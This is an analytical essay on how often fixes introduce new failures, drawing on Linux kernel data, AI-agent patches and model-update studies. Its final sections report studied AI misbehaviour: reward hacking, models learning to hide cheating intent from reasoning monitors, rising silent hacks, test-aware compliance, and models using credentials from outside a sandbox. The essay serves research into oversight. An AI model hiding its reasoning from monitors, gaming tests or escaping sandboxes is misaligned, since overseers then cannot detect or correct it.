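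Another bias comes from which fixes end up in the sample. In 2018, Levin argued that fixes which developers rushed in near the end of a release cycle had less testing and caused more of the regressions in stable kernels. Torvalds (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, replied that this was mostly selection. Late in a cycle, developers hold back minor fixes for the next release and send only the critical ones. Critical fixes tend to touch subtle code, so they would cause more trouble even if testing time made no difference at all. Torvalds accepted that less testing might also do harm, but thought the correlation couldn't show it. (Levin's evidence on this point was five cases. In at least one of them the fix was fine in the main kernel and failed in the stable one only because the maintainers hadn't copied over another patch that it needed.)

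Suppose a project makes 100 urgent fixes with a ratio of 0.2 and 900 routine ones with a ratio of 0.03. Together they introduce 47 failures, so the overall ratio is 0.047. Someone who studies only the urgent fixes will report a ratio about four times as high. If the team does the urgent fixes first, its ratio will fall from 0.2 to 0.03 even if no one becomes more careful. To find out whether longer testing helps, a team should compare fixes of similar severity.

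### What other studies counted

Most other estimates give the share of fixes that are bad. *Towards Understanding Software Evolution* (Purushothaman and Perry) covers about two million lines of telephone-switch software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) samples fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes figures from Capers Jones, a long-time collector of software statistics. *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) follows Fixes tags back from one kernel fix to the next, and Wu has also given an overall share of bad fixes for the kernel.

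The last column converts each share into a ratio, assuming Poisson offspring:

| Source | What counted as a bad fix | Share of fixes | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purushothaman and Perry | A later bug fix changed the same lines | nearly 40% | 0.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | The fix was wrong and affected users | at least 14.8–24.4% | 0.16–0.28 |
| Yin and colleagues, concurrency bugs only | The fix was wrong | 39% | 0.49 |
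| Jones, typical software | The repair contained a new defect | about 7% | 0.07 |
| Jones, complex and badly structured software | The repair contained a new defect | up to more than 20% | 0.22 or more |
| Wu, Linux kernel | The patch was incorrect | about 6% | 0.06 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Linux regressions | The fix caused another known regression | 3.9% | 0.04 |

The highest figure, Purushothaman and Perry's "nearly 40 percent", has the weakest support. They looked at lines that developers had changed at least twice. If the second change was a bug fix, they assumed the first had been in error. But the second change might have fixed an older defect, a possibility they dismissed after looking at a sample. The figure also seems to come from a chart of how developers classified the second change. Fixes whose lines nobody touched again don't appear in that chart, so the share among all fixes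 must be lower.

They also found that less than 4 percent of one-line changes led to an error, and that the chance approached 50 percent only for changes of more than 500 lines. About 95 percent of all changes were shorter than 50 lines, and they cite earlier work in which bug fixes were smaller than other changes. It therefore seems unlikely that 40 percent of fixes go wrong. But they looked only at the changed lines, so they missed any damage a fix did elsewhere in the program.

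Yin and colleagues probably have the best figures for fixes that reach users. Their figures are higher than Jones's partly because they also counted a fix as incorrect if it failed to cure the original bug, while Jones counted only new defects. Those failed fixes belong in the ratio. The sample contained only bugs that survived past release, which may be harder than average to fix. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of several tasks running at once, were the hardest. In 27 percent of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never touched the files before, which fits Brooks's complaint about repairs by people who didn't write the code.

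The figure from Xiao and colleagues is low because they counted only regressions that had a report in the kernel's bug database and a known culprit. Of 1,542 commits that fixed such a regression, 60 had also caused one. Their data also include rare evidence on repairs to repairs, where a separate ratio can decide whether the loop ends. They found 100 chains of at least two regressions, and five of those reached a third. That suggests a ratio of about 0.05 for the second round, close to the 0.04 for the first, although many of the chains overlap, so there are fewer than 100 independent cases. In one of the longer chains, the developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix", and three successive fixes to graphics memory took 290 days.

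Wu and colleagues found 3,706 kernel patches between 2012 and 2022 that had fixed a bug and later needed a fix themselves. The longest chains had six commits. The team then built KLAUS, a tool that tests a patch by focusing on the data it affects, and ran it on several hundred patches. It found 30 incorrect patches that the usual tests had missed, three of which had introduced bugs that were easier to exploit than the ones they fixed. So the introduction ratio for these patches was higher than the tags alone would have shown.

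The unit, here commits or releases, matters as much as the method. In 2018, kernel developers were discussing a regression rate of about 0.15 percent of commits, which Guenter Roeck had estimated from bugs that turned up after a stable release. Gilbert (2018), in *Stable trees and release time*, replied that CoreOS, a version of Linux for servers, had shipped 11 kernels from the 4.14 series, and that five of them had regressions that affected users. The two figures are compatible. At the series' average of about 91 commits per update, 4.14.55 had received about 5,000 commits, and 0.15 percent of those is seven or eight, close to the six regressions Gilbert listed.

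LWN's rate for users of the 4.14 series is at least 30 times Roeck's. Most bugs that get a Fixes tag evidently never bother anyone enough to complain, so a team that counts complaints will get a very low ratio.

### A team above the threshold

Gerald Weinberg and the consultant Johanna Rothman used a similar measure, the *fault feedback ratio*, which is the number of fixes that require more work divided by the total number of fixes. In 2005, on the AYE Conference's discussion page *FaultFeedbackRatio*, Jim Bullock described temporarily running engineering at a company where the team had needed about three tries, and sometimes six, to fix a feature-sized piece of work. Almost no first try succeeded, and first tries averaged more than one bad side effect each.

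If the unit is a piece of work, the ratio for first tries was above two, since nearly every try left the piece unfixed and added more than one new problem. But Bullock also said that the team fixed about half of the individual faults it tried to fix. If each piece contained five faults, a first try left 2.5 of them and added slightly more than one, which makes about 3.5 new or remaining faults per five attempted, a ratio of 0.7. The team is then below the threshold when the unit is a fault, though far above it when the unit is a piece of work. Bullock warned that the ratio "flails all over the place" depending on the unit. The fault is the right unit for a patching loop, provided each fault needs its own fix, but the figure of five faults per piece is only a guess.

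The team improved quickly. From about February to the end of June it delivered a build a week, each with about five pieces of work, and only four pieces of broken code got through, or roughly 4 in 100. Two were new errors and two were incomplete repairs. The improvement came from checking changes together before they went into a build. During those checks the team still sent back about a quarter of the work, mostly over matters of judgment. The ratio measured after a build fell partly because the team now caught mistakes earlier, before they were counted.

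### Patches written by AI agents

We can't yet tell from the kernel's records whether AI-written fixes have a different ratio. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, found that only 31 of 14,251 commits had a tag disclosing help from a coding tool, and noted that many contributors leave the tag out. The number of AI-written fixes is no longer small. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports on their role in a recent kernel release.

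*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 4,505 changes that AI coding agents had written and open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, about 4.1 percent had received a follow-up fix that the study could verify. In a comparison within the same projects and over the same period, 3.3 percent of the agents' changes and 2.1 percent of those written by people had received such a fix, so the odds of one were about 1.6 times as high for the agents' changes. Half of the follow-up fixes within 30 days came in the first week.

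These figures are not effective ratios because the changes include new features as well as fixes, the study counted only the first follow-up fix for each change, and the 30-day follow-up is short compared with the kernel's median of 0.7 years. Comparing agents with people is more useful because both groups had the same follow-up. But Torvalds's objection applies here too, since agents and people may get different kinds of tasks even within one project.

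*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes directly instead of relying on complaints. An agent had written each fix to make a program faster, but nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. If a fix that doesn't work counts as one offspring, those nine alone give a ratio of 0.3, although with only 30 fixes the true share could easily be anywhere from 13 to 47 percent. Nearly half of the fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show whether the fix worked.

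Slow code rarely produces a bug report, so most of those nine might never have led to a follow-up fix. That may explain much of the gap between 4 percent and 30 percent, and it means a low rate of follow-up fixes is poor evidence that agents' patches work. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran automatic quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents and similarly found that a project's acceptance of a fix was weak evidence of its quality. The agents that seemed to introduce more problems had mostly just written larger changes, so comparisons between agents should account for the number of lines changed.

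### A realistic range

For a mature project with code review and regular testing, an effective ratio between 0.05 and 0.3 is realistic. The early 4.4 fixes (0.06 to 0.18), Jones's typical figure, and the main estimate from Yin and colleagues all fall within that range. For concurrency bugs or badly structured code, 0.2 to 0.5 is more likely. Agents' patches probably fall somewhere in the same ranges, but nobody has yet followed a set of their bug fixes long enough to say where. Until someone does, a team that relies on these patches should measure its own ratio and check that they fix the bugs they are meant to fix.

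A precise estimate of the ratio is of little use within the first range. A project with 100 known failures needs about 105 fixes at a ratio of 0.05 and about 143 at 0.3.

Most of the methods in these studies could not have produced a ratio above one, so the results don't show that such ratios never occur. Neither the share of bad fixes nor the fault feedback ratio can exceed 100 percent, however many failures each bad fix introduces. In LWN's method, every repair of an earlier fix is itself a commit in the series, so the repairs can never outnumber the commits.

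The project in the opening example starts with 100 failures and has a true ratio of 1.1. After ten rounds it has made about 1,594 fixes, and all but the first 100 repaired failures caused by earlier fixes. LWN's method would give a ratio of 1,494/1,594, or 0.94, even though the backlog is growing without limit. A result just below one on that method is therefore alarming. The kernel's 0.05 to 0.16 is far lower, which is much better evidence of convergence than merely being below one.

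The projects that get studied are also a biased sample, because researchers need years of records and a project whose fixes kept making things worse would probably not last that long. Shooman and Natarajan's managers had seen such projects end in a rewrite or a new team. Bullock's account is unusual because someone stayed to fix the process and then wrote about it.

A team that suspects its ratio is above one should leave out its newest fixes, whose side effects haven't had time to appear, and count all the offspring of the older ones, including those not yet repaired. In the example, the about 1,358 fixes from the first nine rounds have 1,494 offspring, which gives the correct ratio of 1.1.

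## Measuring the ratio in AI training

Kernel developers can often trace a bug to the commit that caused it, but nobody can trace a trained model's failure to a particular training update. Each update slightly changes millions or billions of parameters, most of which affect the model's behaviour on almost any input. Training that fixes one failure may therefore change the model's answer to an unrelated question.

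Failures in a model are also hard to separate from one another. It is often unclear beforehand whether training that stops a chatbot from flattering users about their essays will also stop it from flattering them about their business plans. One update may repair hundreds of failing cases and break others, so no one can tell which repair caused which breakage. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a case can fail today and pass tomorrow even if the model hasn't changed.

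### Counting broken and repaired cases

A workable measure gives up on tracing causes. The team runs the old and new versions on the same fixed test set and divides the number of newly broken cases by the number of newly repaired ones. An update that repairs 300 of 10,000 cases and breaks 120 has a ratio of 0.4. (With counts of that size, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.32 to 0.50.)

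Some of those changes will be random. To estimate how many, the team can run the unchanged old model twice. Suppose 40 cases go from right to wrong between the two runs and about 40 go the other way. Subtracting 40 from each count gives 80/260, or 0.31. Random changes are about equally common in both directions, so they pull the ratio towards one, and an update that did nothing would have a raw ratio of about one. The subtraction assumes that the new version varies as much between runs as the old one. A more reliable method, which takes more compute, is to run every case several times on both versions and count only the changes too large to be luck.

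The rise in correct answers equals the number of cases repaired minus the number broken. If a study reports *b* broken cases and a rise of *g* correct answers, the number repaired is *b* + *g*, and the ratio is *b*/(*b* + *g*). Few studies report repairs directly, so most of the ratios below come from this formula.

The formula also shows that the ratio is below one exactly when the test score goes up. Developers rarely release an update that lowers their main scores, so a released update nearly always has a ratio below one on the tests its developers watched. That is weak evidence that patching converges, for much the same reason that a result just below one was weak evidence in LWN's kernel counts. The ratio's distance below one and its value on tests the developers weren't watching are more informative.

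Researchers call a newly broken case a *negative flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong, but some later studies divide by only the cases the old model got right. If the old model in the example got 9,000 cases right, the rate is 1.2 percent by the first definition and 1.3 percent by the second. Neither definition counts repairs, so a negative flip rate can't be meaningfully compared with the convergence threshold.

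Several test cases can also share one underlying failure. The 120 broken cases might all come from a single new failure, such as leaving out the units in an answer, which one fix would correct. If the broken cases have 3 causes, the ratio of new failures to repaired ones is 0.1 if the repaired cases had 30 causes, and 3 if they had only one. A team that wants to use the threshold should therefore read its broken cases and group them by likely cause.

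### A low ratio may not last

In the branching models, each fix causes its own side effects. In training, each update causes side effects regardless of how many failures it repairs, so early ratios look too good.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases fail at first. Each update repairs 30 percent of the failing cases and breaks one in 75 of the working ones:

| Update | Failing before it | Repaired | Broken | Ratio |
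|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 820 | 246 | 122 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 696 | 209 | 124 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 553 | 166 | 126 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 445 | 134 | 127 | 0.95 |

The number of failing cases levels off at about 426, where each update breaks as many cases as it repairs. The resting level in Challet and Le Du's model of a program made of parts is calculated the same way. A branching process with a constant ratio of 0.4 would have predicted that the team could clear all 1,000 cases.

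Saving up failures and fixing them in fewer, larger updates would help if a large update breaks no more than a small one. It may break more, because heavier training can do more damage. Either way, a team should measure the ratio again after every update rather than extrapolate from the first.

### Cases outside the test set

The measure can't detect damage to anything that the test set leaves out. One example is training against *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two ways a model can change its answer: it can abandon a correct answer when the user objects without giving new information, or correct a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. Developers want less of the first and more of the second, but according to the paper's title, suppressing the first can impair the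 second.

This is a real fix with a real side effect. If the test set contains only baseless objections, the fix breaks nothing and its ratio is zero. Suppose instead that a team tests 1,000 questions, of which the model at first gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Training cuts the share of right answers that the model abandons from 40 to 10 percent, which repairs 210 cases. It also cuts the share of wrong answers that the model corrects from 80 to 60 percent, which breaks 60. The ratio is 60/210, or 0.29. (Dividing the change in one percentage by the change in the other would give 0.67, which is wrong because the two groups differ in size.)

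Accuracy tests can also miss security failures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes *robustness negative flips*, in which an update makes a model less robust to attack on particular inputs. The model could still answer the ordinary version of each input correctly, so an accuracy test would show no breakage. Training can also hide a failure without removing it, making a broken case look repaired, as the next section discusses.

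### Updates between model versions

The most detailed recent figures are for general updates, which aim to improve a model overall rather than fix particular failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small, openly available language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama), Mistral and Google (Gemma). Both versions answered the same questions, always choosing the most probable next word, so rerunning a model would give the same answers.

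The table shows the results for 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the ratios for GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems:

| Update | Broken, MMLU-Pro | Repaired, MMLU-Pro | Ratio, MMLU-Pro | Ratio, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 277 | 259 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 365 | 428 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 234 | 288 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
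| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 274 | 520 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 217 | 643 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Across these five updates and all six tests Sheng and Lu used, the 30 ratios range from 0.06 to 1.07, with a median of about 0.54. The figures for maths and code are approximate because the study left out answers that ran past a length limit. The smaller tests give very rough ratios. On one set of 164 programming problems, the Qwen 2.5 to 3 update broke 15 and repaired about 17, a ratio of 0.88, but sampling error alone would allow anything from about 0.4 to 1.8.

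The ratio is mostly low when the new model is much better than the old one. Across the five updates, the number of broken MMLU-Pro cases ranges from 217 to 365, less than a factor of two, while the number of repairs ranges from 259 to 643. The ratios in this table therefore differ mainly because some updates repaired more cases than others.

On the multiple-choice tests, the cases that broke were mostly questions on which the old model had not been confident, but this was less true in maths and code. *ELODI* (2022), an earlier study of negative flips, notes that they include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence as well as borderline cases. Rechecking only the cases on which the old model was unsure would therefore miss some of those that break.

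Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, accounted for randomness by asking each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, 321 questions reliably improved and 270 reliably got worse, a ratio of 0.84. The percentages given for the whole test, 11.0 improved and 10.3 worse, don't quite match those counts and give a ratio of 0.94. For Qwen 2.5 to 3, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, a ratio of 0.83. Sheng and Lu's ratios for the same two updates were 1.07 and 0.85. The Llama ratio was close to one by either method, but it isn't clear whether it was above or below one.

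(Cacioli also swapped the version labels at random and found that the 254 worsened Qwen questions were no more than such swapping could produce. But swapping labels changes only the direction of each change, so this doesn't show that the changes were noise.)

A single run did not reliably show which questions had changed. In the Llama update, it flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed by the ten-run standard. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be fairly reliable.

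The overall ratio can also hide a decline in one subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, where about 1.5 answers got worse for every one that improved. Qwen 3 declined in law, with a ratio of 1.25.

### Training for a new skill

Ratios well above one do occur when training aims at one skill and the test covers others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on 12 public benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning before and after about 30 training runs by other developers. Some runs trained a model to follow instructions, and others trained it in coding, maths or step-by-step reasoning.

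All of these tests are multiple-choice, so some apparent changes are just lucky guesses. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer picks at random from *k* options. If the old version has accuracy *a* and the new one *a*′, the share of cases that go from right to wrong by luck alone is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *a*′)/(*k* − 1)

and the share that go from wrong to right by luck is the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract this from both counts. Doing the same for Sheng and Lu's Gemma update, with ten options per question, removes 133 cases from each count and lowers the ratio from 0.34 to 0.16. For the Llama update, it raises the ratio from 1.07 to about 1.2. The correction is probably too strong here, because it assumes that the two versions guess independently, and closely related models are likely to make similar guesses.

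After the correction, Harmon and colleagues' results include these:

| Training run | Broken, % of cases | Repaired, % of cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 32 billion parameters: reasoning, few examples | 2.6 | 6.2 | 0.42 |
| QwQ, 32 billion: reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7 billion: following instructions | 8.2 | 11.0 | 0.75 |
| Intellect-2, 32 billion: reasoning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
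| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion: coding | 7.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7 billion: coding | 17.7 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenMath2, 8 billion: maths | 28.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The ratio is above one in 14 of the runs, or nearly half. Most of the 14 trained a model heavily on code or maths. Their developers wanted better coding or maths, and these tests mostly measure other things, so a ratio above one doesn't make them bad training runs. But a fix that uses a large amount of narrow training data could also have a ratio above one.

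Intellect-2's training run changed fewer than 3 percent of the answers, so its ratio of 0.93 is less alarming than it looks. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the run left the model largely as it was. Researchers should therefore always report the ratio together with the two counts used to calculate it.

The overall ratio depends heavily on the choice of test questions. QwQ's overall ratio is 0.52, but it is 0.07 on maths questions and 5.4 on the "culture" questions (about sports and film recommendations). A different mix of questions could have put the overall ratio almost anywhere between 0.07 and 5.4.

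Many of the broken cases probably come from a few failures. Some of the models trained on code answered with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a piece of code. A failure like that could break thousands of cases, but a little more training might fix it. OpenMath2 broke 17.1 percent of maths questions and repaired only 6.9 percent, which suggests that much of the damage was to the way it gave answers rather than to its knowledge.

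### Earlier work on negative flips

Studies from before 2025 found a similar spread on older models. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) looked at four updates. Two were between versions of Microsoft's small Phi models, one was from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and one was between versions of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama. They retrained each model for each task and tested the old and new versions on questions about everyday situations, common sense and school maths. The 12 ratios run from 0.06 to 1.07, coincidentally the same range as in Sheng and Lu's study.

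A low ratio can make an update look better than it is when the old model was very weak, because there were few correct answers to break. Phi 1 solved only 3.4 percent of the maths problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30 percent, for a ratio of 0.07, one of the lowest. But the update broke 2.0 percent of all cases, more than half of those that Phi 1 had got right.

Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage by training a small add-on to the new model. When the model with the add-on got the next word wrong during training, it learned to copy the old model's predictions, and otherwise it learned to copy the new model's. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on the questions about everyday situations, the add-on cut the share of broken cases from 10.3 to 6.1 percent and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, so the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.47. It helped much less when the new model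 was already far better than the old one.

Several other methods use the old model as a guide. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes focal distillation, which copies only the old model's correct predictions, and also tries to preserve the margin by which the old model scored the right answer above the others. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) instead lets the model either give its answer or abstain, and limits how many originally correct answers it may lose by abstaining. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging the old and new models' weights did not reliably help.

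A developer can also keep the old model running and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 percent of requests in three examples. In the best one, it avoided 29 percent of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no net gain, because using the old model also brought back some errors that the update had fixed.

### Repeated rounds of finding and fixing

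General updates are only a stand-in for the patching loop. A few older studies followed actual rounds of finding failures and training against them, but their results don't yield a ratio.

Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle to make its Phi-3 models safer. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes several rounds in which one team attacked the model to find weaknesses and another prepared new training data, retrained the model and tested it again. The cycle significantly reduced harmful output in a range of scenarios. That reduction is the number of failures repaired minus the number introduced, so it can't show how many new failures each round introduced. A round that cut harmful answers by 100 might have repaired 110 and introduced 10, or repaired 1,000 and introduced 900.

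*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) covers more rounds, 20 in total. In each round, people wrote examples meant to fool a language model, and the researchers added 550 new examples to the training data and updated the model. People fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success against a model that never changed stayed about level. The decline is therefore unlikely to have come from the writers getting tired or running out of ideas.

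This looks like convergence, but the rate at which people fool a model isn't a ratio of new failures to fixes, and a search that finds less and less may be missing new failures elsewhere. All the examples were based on the same ten passages, which limited where people could look. (A search that itself changes in response to each fix is a harder test, and a later section covers it.)

The clearest evidence that fixing one failure can cause another comes from image recognition. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied *shortcuts*, misleading cues that a model learns because they usually go with the right answer. They built an image set in which 95 percent of city cars had a city background and 95 percent had a city object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars had matching country backgrounds and objects. They measured how far accuracy fell when the background,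 the object or both didn't match the car. Several methods designed to make a model rely less on one cue made it rely more on another.

They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cardboard boxes in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, have a watermark in the middle, and models trained on them had learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a box. Adding a watermark raised a standard model's accuracy on pictures of boxes by 40 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a version trained to rely less on texture by 52 points, so that version seems to have relied more on the watermark to recognise boxes. But across all kinds of object, the watermark lowered that version's accuracy by 17 points and the standard model's by 27, so the evidence is mixed.

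Under the earlier rule, a shortcut counts as a new failure if a fix strengthens it and cases that used to be right go wrong, but not if the fix only exposes it. The study's measures don't give a ratio either, because they compare different groups of pictures rather than the same picture before and after a fix.

Editing individual facts in a model comes closest to patching code, since each edit aims to change a single stored fact, such as who holds an office. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited a model many times in sequence. The model lost earlier edits and some of its general abilities, slowly at first and then abruptly. A ratio that rises with each fix would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of a project that seems nearly finished before its backlog starts to grow. A measurement from the first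 few edits would not have shown the abrupt loss.

### Two changes with unexpectedly wide effects

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows that the update was meant as a general improvement, not a fix. It combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

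OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The account doesn't include the number of cases the update broke or repaired. A ratio based on the test results would probably have been reassuring, but it would have been a poor measure of harm, because one failure affected a large share of conversations. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which removed both the side effect and the improvements.

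The other case was a deliberate experiment, not a fix or an attempted improvement. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

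When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the wider effect disappeared. So the damage depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, not just on the code. The experiment has no meaningful ratio, because the training wasn't meant to repair anything. But it is relevant to patching because a developer might also fix a specific failure by training on a few thousand narrow examples, and the experiment shows that such training can change a model's behaviour in general. A test set of coding tasks would have missed most of the change.

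### What range to assume

For general updates to a model, tested on broad benchmarks, ratios have ranged from 0.06 to about 1.1, and the middle half of Sheng and Lu's 30 ratios lies between about 0.3 and 0.75. When the new version is only slightly better than the old one, the ratio is typically 0.7 to 1.1. Heavy training on a narrow skill has produced ratios from about one to nearly seven on tests of other abilities.

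None of these figures is for a targeted fix. A team with no measurements of its own might assume a ratio between 0.3 and 1 for such a fix, though the ratio could be higher if the fix needs a lot of narrow training data. This range is well above the 0.05 to 0.3 for mature software, but the two aren't really comparable, because the AI range counts test cases and the software range counts repairs.

There is very little evidence for even this wide range. The ratios come from openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current ones, and from public tests that mostly measure knowledge, maths and coding, not safety. They also describe single updates, so they can't show whether the ratio rises over many rounds. Developers already run old and new versions of their models on the same tests, so they could publish the number of broken and repaired cases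 after each safety fix with almost no extra work.

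## Checking whether training fixes hide failures

A failing test case can start to pass because training removed the failure or because training made it harder to find. Suppose a team trains against 100 known failures and every fix only hides its target. The next search finds nothing, so the effective ratio is zero and the patching loop ends after one round. But all 100 failures still need fixing, so the introduction ratio is one under the rule for fixes that don't work.

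Partial hiding can also move a project below the convergence threshold. If each fix introduces 1.2 new failures and the team finds 90 percent of them, the effective ratio is 1.08 and the backlog grows. If training then lowers the detection probability to 60 percent, the effective ratio drops to 0.72 and the backlog shrinks, while hidden failures accumulate faster. The team can't distinguish this from better fixes by counting the failures found per fix, so it also has to measure the detection probability before and after the fix.

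### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers search it for signs of *reward hacking*, scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

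Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and solutions with features typical of reward hacking became 26 percent more common.

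These three figures have different denominators. It is tempting to read the first as a 61 percent fall in the number of hacks that the model openly discussed, but it is a fall in the frequency of certain words. A model that used to mention a hack five times and now mentions it twice has cut the words by 60 percent and still disclosed the hack. The choice of reading decides whether hacking went up or down:

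| Per 100 hacks at the start | Start | End, if hacks rose 26% | End, if openly discussed hacks fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 54 |

The middle column is the better estimate because it uses a measure of the solutions themselves, though a solution can look like a hack without being one. Silent hacks probably increased in any case. Their share more than tripled, so their number could have fallen only if the total fell by more than 69 percent, and there is no sign of a drop that large in Google's figures.

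Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. But this isn't evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise, because ordinary training can also teach a model to hack more.

A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 89 percent of the hacks at the start and 64 percent at the end. With an introduction ratio of 1.2, that alone would lower the effective ratio from 1.07 to 0.76. (This treats each hack as a separate failure, which overstates the number of fixes needed but doesn't affect the direction of the change.)

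### The same effect in a deliberate experiment

OpenAI researchers had already tested such a penalty on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. GPT-4o caught about 95 percent of the two most common kinds of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions.

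The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. The model cheated less and did better work after a little of this training, but with more of it, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

The same fix can work at first and later hide failures, so a team that measures its detection probability only once, after a successful early round, could misjudge it in every later round.

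OpenAI now aims to keep strong training pressure off the written reasoning and to report in its system cards (the documents that accompany new models) how well monitors can follow that reasoning. Other developers haven't always kept training pressure off the reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists reasoning exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot" among its subjects.

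Even reasoning that nobody has penalised may become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI researchers monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason more without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read, so the detection probability may fall between versions even if no fix caused the drop.

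### When a model suspects a test

A model can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model considered breaking an instruction not to use code, worked out that a reviewer would see the violation, and decided to comply. Its behaviour was correct, but the reason it gave would not apply where nobody was checking.

The largest recent improvement on a safety test raises the question of whether training fixed the failures or hid them. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos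 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

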